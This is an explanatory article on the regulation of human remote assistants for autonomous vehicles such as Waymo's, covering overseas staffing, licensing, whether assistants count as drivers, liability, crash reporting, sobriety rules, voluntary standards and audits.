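Of the seven companies, only Waymo uses assistants abroad. They make up half of its remote assistance workforce, and some are in the Philippines. Waymo says all its assistants must hold a driving licence and that it checks their driving history and criminal record. It also tests their colour vision and spatial recognition, and screens them for drugs when they start and later on. Its emergency team works only in the United States.

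The remote assistants abroad need a local driving licence, not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that road rules vary between countries and that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American rules. California's rules probably don't prohibit the practice. They require "a valid driver's license" without specifying who must have issued it. Companies must record the issuing jurisdiction, but that could mean only another American state.

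The licence rule may have more effect on Motional. A few of its assistants can't get a licence because of a physical disability, and California's rule makes no exception. It's hard to see how excluding them improves safety, since someone who can't press a pedal may still be able to recognise a school bus's stop arm.

A licence is weak evidence of skill at this job, because passing a test of driving and traffic law is different from reading an unfamiliar street on a screen within seconds. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so working in the United States doesn't guarantee a right answer either. One error can't show whether assistants in the United States or abroad make more mistakes, but Waymo could find out by comparing its centres' error rates on the same kinds of question. Testing assistants on the traffic law of each city they serve would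 also meet the senator's concern more directly than requiring an American licence, which they might have earned in a state with different rules.

The security argument for keeping staff in the country is stronger. Markey fears that a hostile group could physically take over a centre abroad and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Waymo's assistants can't steer, which limits what an intruder could do, but false answers sent to many cars at once could still block streets or send cars past stopped school buses. Markey wants all remote assistance for American vehicles to happen in the United States. According to his letter, which relies on a 2020 paper, Florida is the only state that requires this.

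### Is a remote assistant a driver?

In San Francisco, a remote assistant once told a Waymo car that a red traffic light was green. The car entered the junction, and a mishap followed involving a crossing vehicle that had right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman suggests that the assistant was driving, since the person who decides to enter a junction against a red light is usually the driver. He thinks any remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably be called driving.

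Waymo told a Senate committee in February 2026 that its vehicle "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task" and that the guidance its staff provide is "just one additional input". Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a car's computer, yet nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. He adds that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it.

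Both sides can cite J3016. California's definition of the driving task, which closely follows that standard, includes recognising and classifying objects and events, and a person who reports the colour of a light is doing that. But under J3016, giving a vehicle information is also remote assistance. The test that Shi and colleagues propose would also class this as remote assistance, because the vehicle uses the answer only at the "sense" stage.

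Koopman's pedal comparison fits some situations better than others. It fits poorly when an assistant advises a car to pass a lorry, because the car can reject the advice if it detects a cyclist in the gap, but would not normally overrule a driver who presses the accelerator. It fits better at a traffic light, or with the school bus in Austin, where the assistant's answer may decide whether the car goes. Calling that answer "advice" describes how it is sent but understates its effect.

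Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car might be said to drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but a person has to supervise it constantly. The label fits badly because a Waymo assistant can answer and then turn to another car. Constant supervision would make more sense as a requirement for answers that the car can't check, such as the colour of a light. The assistant could have to keep watching, with a stop button, until the car has cleared the junction.

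His more practical proposal is to set the label aside and ask whether the vehicle and its remote staff are acceptably safe together. This is the better question, because safety depends both on the car requesting help when it needs it and on the remote assistant answering correctly. Measuring their combined safety requires figures that the companies have so far withheld.

### What depends on the label

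The label still matters legally. If California treated an answer about a traffic light as real-time performance of "part" of the driving task, any assistant who gave one would need a state permit and a clean driving record. Waymo would struggle to meet these requirements for its staff abroad, because California counts violation points under its own Vehicle Code. The state has for now sided with the companies by creating a separate category for assistants.

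The label may matter less to an injured person. Under ordinary American negligence law, an employer generally has to pay for mistakes its employees make at work, whether they drive or advise. The victim would usually still have to prove carelessness or a vehicle defect, which is harder than claiming under the German rules. Before a company tests vehicles in California, it must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. This makes it more likely that a victim can collect any damages owed, but it doesn't settle who is at fault.

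The label matters more to the remote assistant, who might be personally sued or charged with a traffic offense if classed as a driver. Koopman wants to call the work driving, but he doubts that blaming "semi-disposable" assistants for crashes would make roads safer, especially if they live outside the jurisdiction. He is probably right, because the company decides what assistants are asked, what they see on screen and how long they have to answer.

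Since 1 July 2026, California police officers who see a vehicle break a traffic law in autonomous mode have been able to issue the company a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The company must forward it to the state within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The state can then demand video and sensor data and, if necessary, restrict the company's permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November. If a remote assistant's wrong answer sends a car through a red light, the notice would therefore lead the state to the company's records, but the assistant would not be fined.

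Crash reports are less clear about the human role. NHTSA's standing order covers crashes in which the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. That may be why Tesla marked its system as "verified engaged" in crashes where a person was steering remotely. In California, a vehicle is in autonomous mode only while the system is performing the driving task, so a car under direct remote control shouldn't count as autonomous.

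A crash that follows a wrong answer from a remote assistant is harder to find in the data, because the automated system was driving. It may be identifiable only if the company mentions the answer in its narrative. California now requires the full content of these federal reports, but a separate entry for any remote input in the minute before a crash would make these cases much easier to count.

### What federal law leaves out

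Federal law affects remote operation mainly by regulating the vehicle. Vehicles must meet federal equipment standards, companies must report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate defects, as it has with Waymo's software. But no federal standard sets qualifications for remote staff, limits how many vehicles one person may help, or caps latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concludes that each company appears to have set its own latency limit.

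Recalls work well for software, because a company can correct the same fault in every car, but they are poorly suited to staff mistakes. If a car acts on a remote assistant's wrong answer without an adequate check, NHTSA could treat that as a defect, but doing so wouldn't address poor training or a shortage of assistants.

The clearest gap in the rules concerns sobriety. In February 2026, Markey wrote that no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober at work. Waymo voluntarily tests its remote assistants for drugs. California's new rules bar people with recent drink-driving convictions from remote driving and require testing for remote drivers of heavy trucks, but the state's requirements for remote assistants don't mention alcohol or drugs.

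The senator compares remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who share responsibility for a flight from the ground and need a federal certificate. Waymo rejects the comparison because dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish, including the weather and the aircraft's condition, while its assistants respond to single requests. A certificate designed for dispatchers would therefore suit remote assistants badly, but the comparison still shows that federal law can license people who affect a vehicle's safety without touching its controls.

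### Voluntary standards and audits

Voluntary standards cover some of what the law omits. AVSC, the industry consortium, published a document on remote assistance in 2023 and later added guidance on training. Markey criticises the 2023 document for containing little about staffing, location or lost connections, and for failing to identify the risks that remote assistance could introduce. BSI Flex 1887, from Britain's national standards body, gives guidance on the human side of remote operation. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, covers the safety case for the whole automated vehicle. It lists what a company should consider but doesn't set a maximum latency or a pass mark for remote staff.

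California gives such documents some indirect force. A company must name the standards and methods behind its safety case, but it can choose them because, as the California DMV explains, no single standard covers automated driving. The company need only submit a description of its evidence, since the evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The state can bring in outside experts to review the case. Experts who see only a description can check whether the argument is coherent, but not whether remote assistants' answers are usually right.

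An independent audit could go further if the auditor had access to the company's records. Checking that a training course exists and that every assistant has completed it is useful, but would probably not have caught the error in Austin. To catch such an error, the auditor would need to check a random sample of assistants' answers against the video. The auditor could also send the centre an unannounced surge of simulated requests and time its replies.

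What the company publishes afterwards matters as much. An outsider can learn from a certificate only that the programme met whatever standard the company chose. A useful summary would give the sample size, the number of wrong answers and the longest wait, and need not reveal anything about how the driving software works.
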